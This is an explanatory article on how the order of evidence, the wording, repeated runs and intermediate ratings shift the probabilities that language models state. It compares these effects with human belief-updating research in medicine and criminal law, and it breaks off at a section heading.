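# Order effects and instability in probability judgments elicited from language models

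## What a model's stated probability is and what stability means

A large language model is a program that continues text. People increasingly use these models to estimate how likely it is that a drug trial will finish, a patient has a certain disease, or a claim is true. The estimate depends partly on things that have no bearing on the question. An order effect is a change in the estimate that comes only from reordering the same material. Instability is a broader term that also includes changes from rephrasing the request or sending the identical request twice.

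Suppose someone asks a model four times for the probability that a late-stage cancer trial will run to completion, supplying the same two facts each time: recruitment is ahead of schedule, and a regulator has just approved a rival drug. The model first answers 67%. With the two facts swapped, it answers 60%, which is an evidence-order effect. With the facts back in their original order but "will run to completion" changed to "will be completed", it answers 71%, which is wording sensitivity. When the original request is repeated verbatim, it answers 65%, and the difference from the first answer of 67% is run-to-run noise.

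A rewording only counts as harmless if it leaves the information alone, and this is easy to get wrong. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models the same new sentence either as something "you learned" or as something "someone said". In 13 of 15 model configurations the hearsay version moved the probability less in the expected direction, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Much of that may be good judgment, since hearsay is weaker evidence. (Jhang also found more updates going the wrong way under the hearsay wording in seven of the configurations, and discounting does not explain those.)

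Forecasters are the most obvious users of these numbers. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built a system that searches the web and puts probabilities on questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, two markets where people bet on future events. Advisers are another group: Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, studied models that estimate the chance of a disease and then recommend what to do about it. Evaluators also have models grade answers and claims, often with no intermediate reasoning in order to save money, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

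### Getting a number out of a model

The prompt is all the text that goes into the model, including the question, the evidence and the instructions about the format of the answer. The model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

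Sampling temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, so token i gets a probability proportional to exp(scoreᵢ / T). Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero, by convention, the software always picks the top one. This removes the randomness of sampling, but *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports token probabilities that differed between runs of the same prompt even at temperature zero. Users also cannot always set the temperature. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, had four models forecast whether 675 real cancer trials would finish, and could not set a temperature for Claude Opus 5.5.

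Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes as a long sequence of intermediate tokens that ideally ends in a correct answer. If the software samples the trace, two runs of the same prompt can produce different text before giving a probability.

Elicitation is the procedure that produces the probability: the prompt, the answer format and the method of reading the answer. There are three main ways to elicit a probability.

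A stated probability can be a **written number**, as when the prompt asks for a probability and the model writes "67". This works with any model, even those that do not expose their token probabilities, which Kumaran and colleagues note is true of most deployed models. Models tend to use few distinct values when they write a probability. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) collected 13,056 answers from each of several models and found fewer than 100 distinct values from any model that wrote its probability as text. The written number seems to be more than a rough copy of the token probabilities. Working mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found that the model's internal activations just after an answer already carried information about the confidence it would go on to state, and that this information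 explained variation that the token probabilities did not.

To get a forecast from token probabilities, the experimenter asks the model for Yes or No, reads the probability it assigned to each word, and divides the figure for Yes by the sum of the two. This gives a fine-grained number from a single pass, but a token's probability depends on all the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took quiz answers that five open models had already given and measured the token probabilities of those same answers after different lead-in text. The mean was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. These are probabilities of an answer's wording, not forecasts of events, but a forecast read from tokens also depends on the preceding text. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) adds that when a model reasons before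 answering, the probability of the first token it writes is not the probability of the answer it reaches.

A model writes "95" as a 9 followed by a 5, with a probability distribution over alternatives at each digit. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes a hybrid method that averages over those alternatives, turning a coarse written number into a continuous one.

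**Frequency over many samples** is the share of Yes answers when the experimenter asks for a plain Yes or No many times. Ten samples give a probability only in steps of ten percentage points. A deeper objection is that the share measures how often the model picks an answer, which can differ from how likely it thinks the answer is. A forecaster who thinks Yes is 70% likely, and has to choose one word, should choose Yes every time. Something like this happened in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), where 300 separate requests to Llama-3.3-70B to name one destination for travellers leaving a given airport produced only two destinations, while a single request for a written distribution produced 35.

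"The model's probability" is shorthand for the result of one elicitation, and other elicitations of the same model can give different results. People dispute whether any of these results should be called a belief. In Jessica's satirical blog dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a speaker replaces "beliefs" with one term after another, getting as far as "pseudo-probability vectors", without satisfying the audience. Yamin and colleagues avoid the dispute by testing whether the stated probabilities could be a rational agent's beliefs. They ask a model for the probability of a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnostic decision. If the decisions track the true diagnosis more closely than the stated probabilities can account for, no rational agent could hold those probabilities as its beliefs, because they leave out information that influenced the decisions. Researchers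 can measure stability without settling the dispute, by repeating an elicitation with one thing changed.

### Why the order of evidence should not matter

The claim that reordering is harmless rests on Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to see in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

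The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the event won't happen. Cao and colleagues built their forecasting system on this form. The model starts from a base probability and gives each further factor a multiplier, and ordinary code does the multiplication.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

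final log-odds = starting log-odds + log(ratio for evidence 1) + log(ratio for evidence 2)

In the cancer trial example, suppose the probability that the trial will finish starts at 50%, fast recruitment is four times as likely in a trial that will finish as in one that will not, and the rival's approval is half as likely. If the recruitment news comes first, the odds go from 1 to 4 and then to 2. If the rival's approval comes first, they go from 1 to ½ and then to 2. Both orders end at 2 to 1, or 67%, but the intermediate probability is 80% in the first and 33% in the second. The recruitment news adds 30 percentage points when it comes first and 33 when it comes second. It adds the same amount to the log-odds in either position, which is why researchers measure belief change on that scale.

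The example assumes that each fact has a fixed weight whatever else is known, which statisticians call conditional independence. Real evidence often overlaps. If two newspapers repeat the same press release, whichever report comes second adds almost nothing. The total weight still does not depend on the order in which the evidence is presented. The weight of A plus the extra weight of B given A equals the weight of B plus the extra weight of A given B, because both sums are the weight of A and B together. The order in which events happened can matter, since a recruitment surge after the rival's approval means something different from one before it. A prompt that dates its evidence conveys the order of events however the items are arranged.

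People do not reliably behave this way, and the belief-adjustment model, a psychological theory of order effects, is meant to predict when early or late evidence will have more influence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether language models can do the calculation, partly on invented protein-classification problems where the starting probabilities and likelihoods were fixed in advance. Models without reasoning traces generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the correct answer exactly and, when they could run code, closely approximated answers that have no closed-form solution. So arithmetic is probably not the main obstacle for current models. In an ordinary forecasting question, nobody supplies the likelihoods, so the model has to estimate how much weight to give "recruitment is ahead of schedule", and that weight can depend on where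 the sentence appears.

Such weights are usually expressed in decibans (dB), calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the unit in 1940 for codebreaking at Bletchley Park. Igoe and colleagues use it to measure how far each experimental result shifts a model's probability. They subtract the log-odds before the result from the log-odds after it and call the difference the weight of evidence.

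| Shift | Odds multiply by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dB | 1.26 | 56% | 92% |
| 3 dB | 2.0 | 67% | 95% |
| 5 dB | 3.2 | 76% | 97% |
| 10 dB | 10 | 91% | 99% |

I. J. Good thought that 1 dB was about the smallest difference in belief a person could reasonably express. In the invented example, the two evidence orders give 67% and 60%, a difference of 1.3 dB.

The scale cannot represent 0% or 100%, because neither has finite log-odds. This is a practical problem with language models. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0 or 100 in 85% of the trials in Fezzi's study. Analysts usually clip such answers, and Fezzi used limits of 0.5% and 99.5% when rescaling the forecasts. With those limits, a jump from 0 to 100 measures 46 dB, but this figure depends on the limits, and ones closer to 0% and 100% would make it larger.

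### Reliability, calibration and accuracy

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across conditions that should not matter. Psychologists have coefficients for it, and these carry over to forecasts. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen: of all the events that get 70%, about 70% should occur. Accuracy is closeness to the outcomes themselves, and the standard measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

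Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

A forecaster who always answers 50% is perfectly reliable and always gets a Brier score of 0.25. If half the events happen, this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely. A noisy forecaster who answers 60% or 80% at random, for a large number of events that each have a 70% chance, is right on average and has an expected Brier score of 0.22, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Always answering 70% would give an expected score of 0.21, so the noise adds 0.01 to the score, which is its variance. The noise also damages calibration, because the events that get 80% happen only 70% of the time.

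Real models can be similarly stable but differ in accuracy. Fezzi sent the same prompts six times for 150 of the cancer trials, and the median standard deviation of the forecasts was between 1.8 and 2.2 percentage points for all four models. Yet on the full set of trials, Brier scores ranged from 0.101 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 0.223 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek also made some very large jumps that the median doesn't reflect. The Brier scores probably make all the models look more accurate than they are, because the models had seen many of the trials in training. Claude could give the exact registry number for 69% of the trials from a description of the design.

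A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. About 75% of those trials finished, so a constant forecast of 75% would score 0.185, and DeepSeek did worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the same kind of base-rate comparison for questions from prediction markets. The score also combines two abilities, ranking likely outcomes above unlikely ones and putting the probabilities on the right scale. Igoe and colleagues tested models on biological hypotheses, half of them true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol would rate the true one as more probable about three times in four, but their probabilities were so poorly scaled that their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast.

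A poor elicitation method can hurt accuracy as much as using a weaker model. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares written probabilities with the share of Yes answers in ten samples, on the same set of market questions. GPT-5 scored 0.165 with written probabilities and 0.239 with sampling, where lower is better. The other four models, all from 2025, also did clearly worse with sampling. The worst of the five scored 0.196 with written probabilities, so GPT-5 with sampling did worse than any of the five with written probabilities.

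### Evidence order and option position

Evidence-order effects are easy to confuse with another kind of order effect, a bias in choosing among answers. In a multiple-choice prompt, a model may favour whichever option comes first or is labelled A, even when the prompt contains no evidence. An evidence-order effect concerns the material the answer is based on, and it can occur when the model writes a number with no options to choose from.

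To distinguish a position bias from an evidence-order effect, an experimenter needs four prompts, one for each combination of evidence order and option order. Suppose Yes gets 67% when it is listed first and 61% when it is listed second, regardless of the order of the evidence. The model then has a position bias of six points and no evidence-order effect. An experimenter who reversed both orders at once would see the same six-point difference and could easily attribute it to the evidence. The remedies also differ, since averaging over both option orders cancels a position bias but leaves any evidence-order effect unchanged.

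## The belief-adjustment model of order effects in people

Psychologists studied evidence-order effects in people decades before language models existed, and their results looked contradictory. Some experiments found primacy, in which early evidence has more influence, and others found recency, in which late evidence does. In *Order effects in belief updating* (*Cognitive Psychology*, 1992), Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model to predict which effect would appear. In the model, a person keeps one number in mind, the current degree of belief, and moves it up or down as evidence arrives.

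### The updating equation

The belief after the kth piece of evidence is:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ [s(xₖ) − R]

Sₖ is the new degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sₖ₋₁ is the belief just before the latest piece of evidence, xₖ, arrived. The person's own rating of xₖ is s(xₖ), and R is the reference point the person compares that rating with. The weight wₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference between s(xₖ) and R goes into the new belief.

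When someone is judging whether a claim is true, R is 0 and the ratings run from −1 (as strong as possible against the claim) to +1 (as strong as possible in favour). The weight then follows a contrast rule:

- for negative evidence, wₖ = α Sₖ₋₁
- for positive evidence, wₖ = β (1 − Sₖ₋₁)

Here α and β are the person's sensitivities to negative and positive evidence, each between 0 and 1. A person who is nearly certain has much more room to lower their belief than to raise it, so negative evidence changes the belief a lot and positive evidence barely changes it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

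Suppose the starting belief is 0.5, both sensitivities are 1, and there are two pieces of evidence, rated +0.6 and −0.6. If the positive piece comes first, its weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the belief rises by 0.5 × 0.6 to 0.8. The negative piece then has a weight of 0.8, so the belief falls by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to 0.32. If the negative piece comes first, the belief falls to 0.2, and the positive piece, now with a weight of 0.8, raises it to 0.68. In both orders the later piece has more influence on the final belief, a recency effect of 36 percentage points.

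A Bayesian would end at 0.5 in both orders. From a starting belief of 0.5, the positive piece moves the odds from 1 to 4 and the negative piece moves them from 1 to ¼, so the two cancel. Each piece shifts the belief by 6 decibans when it comes first. In the belief-adjustment model, the negative piece takes the belief from 0.8 to 0.32 when it comes second, a shift of 9.3 decibans, or about 50% more than when it comes first.

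In the model, positive evidence closes a fixed fraction p of the gap between the current belief and 1, and negative evidence removes a fixed fraction n of the belief itself. Two positive pieces shrink the same gap, so their order doesn't matter, and neither does the order of two negative pieces. When one piece is positive and the other negative, the final belief is higher by exactly p × n if the negative piece comes first. In the example, that difference is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It doesn't depend on the starting belief, and it grows as the two pieces get stronger.

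### Two kinds of task and two response modes

Hogarth and Einhorn distinguish evaluation from estimation. In evaluation, the person treats each piece of evidence as counting for or against a claim, as in the example above. In estimation, the person treats each piece as a value on the same scale as the answer, such as another forecaster's probability, and R becomes the current belief. The equation then describes a moving average:

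Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ [s(xₖ) − Sₖ₋₁]

The same evidence can raise a belief in evaluation and lower it in estimation. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a claim and receives a mildly encouraging report. In evaluation, their confidence rises a little, as it would with any positive evidence. In estimation, their confidence falls if the report amounts to "about 60%".

Their predictions also differ when all the evidence points the same way. Suppose a person in estimation mode always moves halfway to the latest figure. Starting from 0.5, the figures 0.6 and then 0.9 lead to 0.725, while 0.9 and then 0.6 lead to 0.65. There is a recency effect even though both figures are above the starting point, because each new figure reduces the weight of the ones before it.

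How often the experimenter asks for an answer also matters. In the step-by-step response mode, people give a judgment after each piece of evidence, while in the end-of-sequence mode they see all the evidence and answer once. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016), a paper about how people learn causes and effects, summarises Hogarth and Einhorn's findings on how people estimate the average of a series of numbers. People who answered repeatedly seemed to store one value and move it part of the way toward each new number, while those who answered once behaved more as if they had remembered some of the numbers and averaged those.

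For end-of-sequence judgments, Hogarth and Einhorn replaced the chain of small updates with a single large one:

Sₖ = S₀ + wₖ [s(x₁, …, xₖ) − R]

Here s(x₁, …, xₖ) is the person's overall impression of the series. Early items count for more in that impression, so the model predicts primacy. But people can only form such an impression if they can hold all the items in mind. When each item is long or unfamiliar, they update after each one instead, even if nobody has asked for intermediate ratings, which again produces recency. In long series, people also become less sensitive to new evidence as they accumulate more of it, so α and β shrink, which favours the early items.

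These assumptions give the following predictions for mixed evidence, where some items are positive and some negative. Hogarth and Einhorn called a series short if it had up to about a dozen items and long if it had 17 or more.

| Series | Items | Step-by-step | End-of-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short | Complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Simple or complex | Shift toward primacy | Shift toward primacy |

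For short series, the prediction depends on the response mode only when the items are simple. The end-of-sequence condition with a short, simple series is therefore the most informative one to test, because a cruder theory in which people always overweight the latest item would also correctly predict the results in the other short-series conditions.

### How the predictions fared

Accounting researchers took up the model early. An auditor collects evidence about a company's books and revises a judgment with each piece, which is the situation the equation describes. The model circulated before its 1992 publication, and *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) already set out its prediction that order has no effect when the evidence is all positive or all negative. By 2005 there were enough accounting experiments for a review chapter, *Belief Revision in Accounting*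 (2005).

Recency with mixed evidence has good support. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments with evaluation tasks, some comparing different groups of people and some comparing the same people across orders. Both designs showed significant recency when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in subjective value, as the p × n result implies, and it persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. But one result with consistent evidence went against the model.

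Doctors show the effect in everyday diagnosis. Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, sent a written case to 400 randomly chosen US family physicians and got 315 usable replies. The physicians judged how likely it was that a young woman with sudden pain on urinating had a urinary tract infection. They all read the same information, but a randomly assigned half saw the history and physical examination first, and the other half saw them last.

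Physicians who saw the history and examination first put the probability of infection at 50.9% on average, while those who saw them last put it at 59.1%. If order made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Bergus and colleagues also calculated the likelihood ratios implied by the physicians' estimates and found that the history and examination carried more weight for the group that read them last. The gap between the two averages is about 1.4 dB. That is far smaller than the effect in the worked example, where both pieces of evidence were strong and both sensitivities were at their maximum, but slightly above I. J. Good's minimum of 1 dB.

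An earlier study by some of the same researchers tested response mode directly, and its results fit the model less well. Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, asked physicians for the probability that a patient had suffered a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. The case included a history of lung cancer, which counted against that diagnosis. Physicians gave lower probabilities when the cancer history came at the end of the case than at the beginning. More experienced and less experienced physicians both showed this recency effect. It also appeared in both response modes, although Chapman and colleagues read the model as predicting primacy for physicians who answered only once.

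The result would support the model if a medical case counts as complex, because the model predicts recency for complex tasks in both response modes. But nobody has a sharp test for whether a case is simple or complex, and an experienced physician may find simple what a student finds hard. Unless researchers classify the task before they see the results, they can use the distinction to reconcile the model with almost any recency effect in end-of-sequence judgments. The safest conclusion from these experiments is that people who judge a short series of conflicting evidence usually lean toward whatever came last. The table's predicted switch to primacy in end-of-sequence judgments is much less secure.

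### When order may reasonably matter

An order effect can be justified when the order is itself evidence, most often because someone chose it. For example, a prosecutor will probably open with the strongest witness available, so if the first witness is weak, the jury may reasonably infer that the prosecutor has nothing better.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this kind of inference with a game. Two contestants could see five sticks, between 1 and 9 inches long, that a judge could not see. One contestant wanted the judge to conclude that the average length was above 5 inches, the other wanted the opposite, and each could show one stick. The 723 people who completed the task first said which stick they would expect each contestant to show, then played the judge. Among the 485 who expected contestants to lead with their strongest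 stick, a stick that only just favoured the contestant's case moved judgments against it, to a mean rating of 34.7, where about 50 is neutral. Among the other 238, the mean was 50.1, so the weak stick had no such effect.

The game isolates the first judgment, so it does not measure an order effect directly, but it shows that people draw conclusions from what a persuader chose to present. The same reasoning applies to what a persuader chose to present first. Barnett and colleagues also found that a model with this social inference accounted for the data better than competing models without it. This reasoning does not apply if the reader knows that a coin toss decided the order.

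Dependence between pieces of evidence is a weaker justification for order effects, because it does not make the correct final probability depend on order. The physicians in the infection study gave different final probabilities when the order changed, so overlap between the examination and the rest of the case cannot explain the difference.

Statisticians call observations exchangeable when their order carries no information. Diaconis and Zabell (1982) illustrate this in *Updating Subjective Probability* with three trials that each come out 0 or 1. The trials are exchangeable for someone who considers 001, 010 and 100 equally likely, and also considers 110, 101 and 011 equally likely. Only the number of ones then matters. Someone who suspects that the process is changing over time should reject exchangeability, because a run of failures followed by successes suggests improvement and the reverse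 suggests decline. Such a suspicion is a reason to care about the order in which the trials happened, but not the order in which their results are presented.

### Uncertain evidence and Jeffrey's rule

Bayes' rule in its ordinary form assumes that the person learns something for certain. Often the evidence is murkier. Suppose a forecaster hears a rumour about recruitment in a drug trial and becomes more confident, but not sure, that recruitment is ahead of schedule. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the possibilities that the evidence bears on, the new probability P* of any event A is:

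P*(A) = Σ P(A | Eᵢ) P*(Eᵢ)

The forecaster assigns new probabilities to the possibilities Eᵢ, then uses the rule to update all other probabilities. Diaconis and Zabell explain that the rule applies when the evidence leaves the conditional probabilities P(A | Eᵢ) unchanged.

Say the trial has an 80% chance of finishing if recruitment is ahead of schedule and a 50% chance if it is not. The forecaster starts at 50% on recruitment being ahead. The rumour would move that to 80%, and a blurry chart would move it to 40%. If the forecaster applies Jeffrey's rule to the rumour and then to the chart, the probability that recruitment is ahead ends at 40%, and the probability that the trial will finish is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 62%. If the chart comes first, those probabilities are 80% and 74%, because the second item overwrites the first. Blomstedt, Mesquita and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis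 of Bayesian analyses*, note that it is well known that changing the order of updates under Jeffrey's rule can change the result, and credit Diaconis and Zabell for this finding.

This example does not show that a rational forecaster can have a 12-point order effect. The chart lowers the odds on recruitment from 1 to ⅔, a factor of 1.5, when it comes first, and from 4 to ⅔, a factor of 6, when it comes second. If the chart had the same evidential force in both positions, it would change the odds by the same factor. The 12-point difference arises because the example describes each piece of evidence by where the belief ends up instead of how far the evidence should move it.

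If the forecaster describes the evidence by its effect on the odds, the rumour multiplies them by 4 and the chart by ⅔. The odds end at 8 to 3 in either order, so the probability that recruitment is ahead is 73% and the probability that the trial finishes is 72%. Jeffrey made a mistake when he wrote about a related repair based on "relevance quotients", ratios of new to old probabilities. Wagner (2021), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, reports that Jeffrey later found the remedy but never discussed it in print. Blomstedt and colleagues also get results that don't depend on order when the uncertain evidence consists of the results of earlier statistical analyses. They average the likelihood over the uncertain values before updating, so each analysis contributes one factor to a product.

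### Starting points and self-questioning

Order can also matter when a person is uncertain about their prior probabilities, and in this case early evidence tends to get more weight (primacy). *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) considers a person who cannot settle on one set of prior probabilities and keeps a range of them. When new evidence arrives, the person drops the priors that made it too unlikely and applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

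A medical version of its example shows the effect. A doctor is considering diagnoses A, B, C and D. Their starting probabilities could be 25% each, or 25%, 12.5%, 50% and 12.5%, or any mixture of the two. Suppose that after each test the doctor keeps only the prior that best fits the result. If the first test rules out D, the doctor keeps the second prior, which gives D the lowest probability. When the next test rules out C, the probability of A becomes 67%. If the tests arrive in the opposite order, the doctor keeps the equal prior and the probability of A becomes 50%. The first result has extra influence because it determines which prior the doctor keeps. A doctor who waited and compared all the priors with both results would get 50% in either order, so the effect is more a result of discarding information than a reason to let order count.

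People forget and simplify, and they cannot redo every past inference. *Evidence Order Bias*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues for a looser standard, under which adults should consider their total current evidence and try to correct for the order in which they learned it, accepting that many small random effects will remain. By that standard, consistently favoring the latest item is worse than random errors of the same size.

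Answering a question may also change a person's beliefs. Moreira and de Barros (2021), in *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates*, apply this idea to question-order effects, in which an earlier question changes the answer to a later one. Their main example is an American opinion poll that asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, with half of the people getting the questions in each order. For Clinton, 53% said yes when his question came first and 59% when it came second. For Gore, the share fell from about three quarters when his question came first to about two thirds when it came second.

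Some psychologists explain such results with the mathematics of quantum mechanics, in which one measurement can disturb the next. Moreira and de Barros argue that ordinary probability is enough. They treat answering a question as a small experiment on oneself: people are not fully aware of their views until someone asks, and thinking about Clinton then shifts a correlated opinion about Gore. Let a be the initial probability of a yes on Clinton, b the same for Gore, and c the probability of a yes on both. After the Clinton question, the probability of a yes on Gore becomes:

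[(2a − 1)c + (1 − a)b] / (2a² − 2a + 1)

With a = 0.4, b = 0.7 and c = 0.35, the figure for Gore falls from 70% to 67%. It does not change if the two opinions are independent (c = ab) or the person is evenly split on Clinton (a = 0.5).

The poll fits that second condition poorly. Clinton's 53% is close to an even split, and with the poll's averages in the formula, Gore's figure stays within two points of where it started, whatever the correlation. The observed drop was around nine points. The formula describes one respondent, so a population of people with firmer and more varied views could shift by more, but the averages alone do not support the explanation. It is also doubtful that the update is rational. A person who starts at 40% on Clinton falls to 31% just by thinking about the question, because the model counts the person's existing opinion a second time as evidence.

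Even if that particular formula is wrong, answering a question may change a person's later answers. This matters for step-by-step experiments on evidence order, because each intermediate rating they ask for is itself an answer. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* lists among its assumptions that repeated questioning did not fundamentally alter how people learned. To test that assumption, an experimenter has to show different groups the same evidence in the same order and ask only some of them for ratings along the way.

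## Evidence order and intermediate ratings: language models compared with people

To separate the effect of evidence order from the effect of an intermediate rating, an experimenter needs four conditions: two orders of the same evidence, each with and without a rating halfway through. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) used this design with Polish judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and people with no legal training. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) then gave the same cases to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025 version).

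### Six criminal cases in two orders

The materials were simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each began with the charges, followed by an incriminating part and an exonerating part in either order. Readers rated the probability that the defendant committed the crime from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). They gave this rating once, at the end, in the one-rating condition, and after each of the two parts in the two-rating condition.

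The 120 people gave 715 final ratings. Bessis and colleagues matched this with 720 trials for each model under each system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the case). Each trial was a new conversation with a randomly chosen case, order and rating condition. The models had to answer with only a number.

The table gives the mean final ratings. Its last column treats 1 as 0% and 10 as 100%, so the deciban figures are only a rough guide.

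| | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Order gap | Gap in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 | 1.2 |

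In every row, the defendant looks guiltier when the incriminating evidence comes last, a recency effect. With one rating, the gap between the two orders for people is close to the 1.4 dB found among physicians judging a possible infection. GPT-4o's gap was larger than people's with one rating and about the same with two. GPT-5.2's gap was much smaller in both conditions.

The 0.23 gap for GPT-5.2 is uncertain, however. Ratings in those two groups had a standard deviation of about 2.4, mostly because the cases differ so much, and random assignment did not give both orders exactly the same mix of cases. With fewer than 200 trials in each group, an uneven mix alone could produce a gap of that size. Bessis and colleagues adjusted for the case in their statistical tests and found a clear order effect in GPT-5.2, but that test averages over the one-rating and two-rating trials, so GPT-5.2 may have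 little or no order effect when it answers only once.

### What an intermediate rating does

When people rated the first part instead of just reading it, their final ratings were more extreme in the direction of the last part, which pointed the opposite way. Rating the first part lowered the mean final rating from 4.54 to 4.00 when the exonerating part came last and raised it from 5.38 to 5.77 when the incriminating part came last, roughly doubling the gap between the two orders. Wojciechowski and colleagues call this the evaluation bias. They found both this bias and the order effect in all the groups they tested, with no evidence that legal professionals were less prone to either.

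GPT-4o differed in that an intermediate rating raised its final rating in both orders, by 0.70 points when the exonerating part came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating part came last. Bessis and colleagues call this a measurement bias. Together, the order and the request for an intermediate rating can move GPT-4o's mean rating from 3.54 to 6.04 on the same six cases. GPT-5.2 was in between. Its mean barely changed when the exonerating part came last (4.79 to 4.75) and rose by 0.33 when the incriminating part came last.

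When Bessis and colleagues analysed people and both models together, they found no significant difference in how much the intermediate rating widened the order gap, although these patterns look distinct. The evidence is stronger that GPT-4o's ratings went up regardless of order, while people's did not.

It isn't clear what causes the change in the models. The model's intermediate rating becomes part of the text it continues, so its final answer may be anchored to that rating. The extra exchange in the conversation might also matter. Bessis and colleagues suggest replacing the intermediate guilt question with a neutral one. If the final ratings still shifted, the extra exchange would be responsible, and if they did not, the effect would depend on judging guilt.

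The belief-adjustment model correctly predicts the direction of the order effects. A criminal case counts as a short series of complex items, for which the model predicts recency whether people answer once or repeatedly. But it explains recency in the one-rating condition by assuming that people already update their belief after each part. If so, asking for an intermediate rating should make no difference, yet the gap doubled. Perhaps some people update as they read while others form one impression at the end, and the extra question makes the second group update as they read too. That could explain the human results, but not why GPT-4o's ratings rose in both orders.

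Another legal experiment makes the human pattern look less general. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 people a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of killing her two sons. The case included four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. People who gave a judgment after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution evidence came last and 48% when it came first. People who read each side's evidence as a block showed no reliable order effect.

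Qiao and Lagnado call the second group end-of-sequence, but its members gave judgments after both the first and second blocks, much like the people who rated the Polish cases twice, where recency was strongest. So one intermediate rating does not always produce strong recency. The difference may come from the cases or from how the experimenters divided the evidence.

In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and then read the other side's as a block. Their average judgments were 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with it first, but the difference was not reliable. Recency in this case seems to have depended on judging the later evidence piece by piece, which is consistent with a belief-adjustment process. The lack of an order effect for blocks is harder to reconcile with the belief-adjustment model's prediction for complex material.

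Qiao and Lagnado also asked how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. They then applied Bayes' rule to each person's answers. The piece-by-piece judgments stayed close to the calculated values at each stage, even though the final judgments depended on order. People were therefore combining their own estimates fairly well. Much of the order effect probably arose because they estimated the same evidence to be stronger in one position than in another.

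Intermediate ratings may also explain some of the disagreement in medicine. Wojciechowski and colleagues report that Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018) revisited the physicians' diagnosis task and found no order effect. One reason they offered was that a 2002 version of the task had asked for an initial judgment, which may have served as an anchor. However, Yearsley and Pothos (2016) found that people asked more often about a hypothetical crime became less likely to move away from their initial belief about the suspect, so more questions do not always increase recency.

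### Other prompts, a lower temperature and the position of the text

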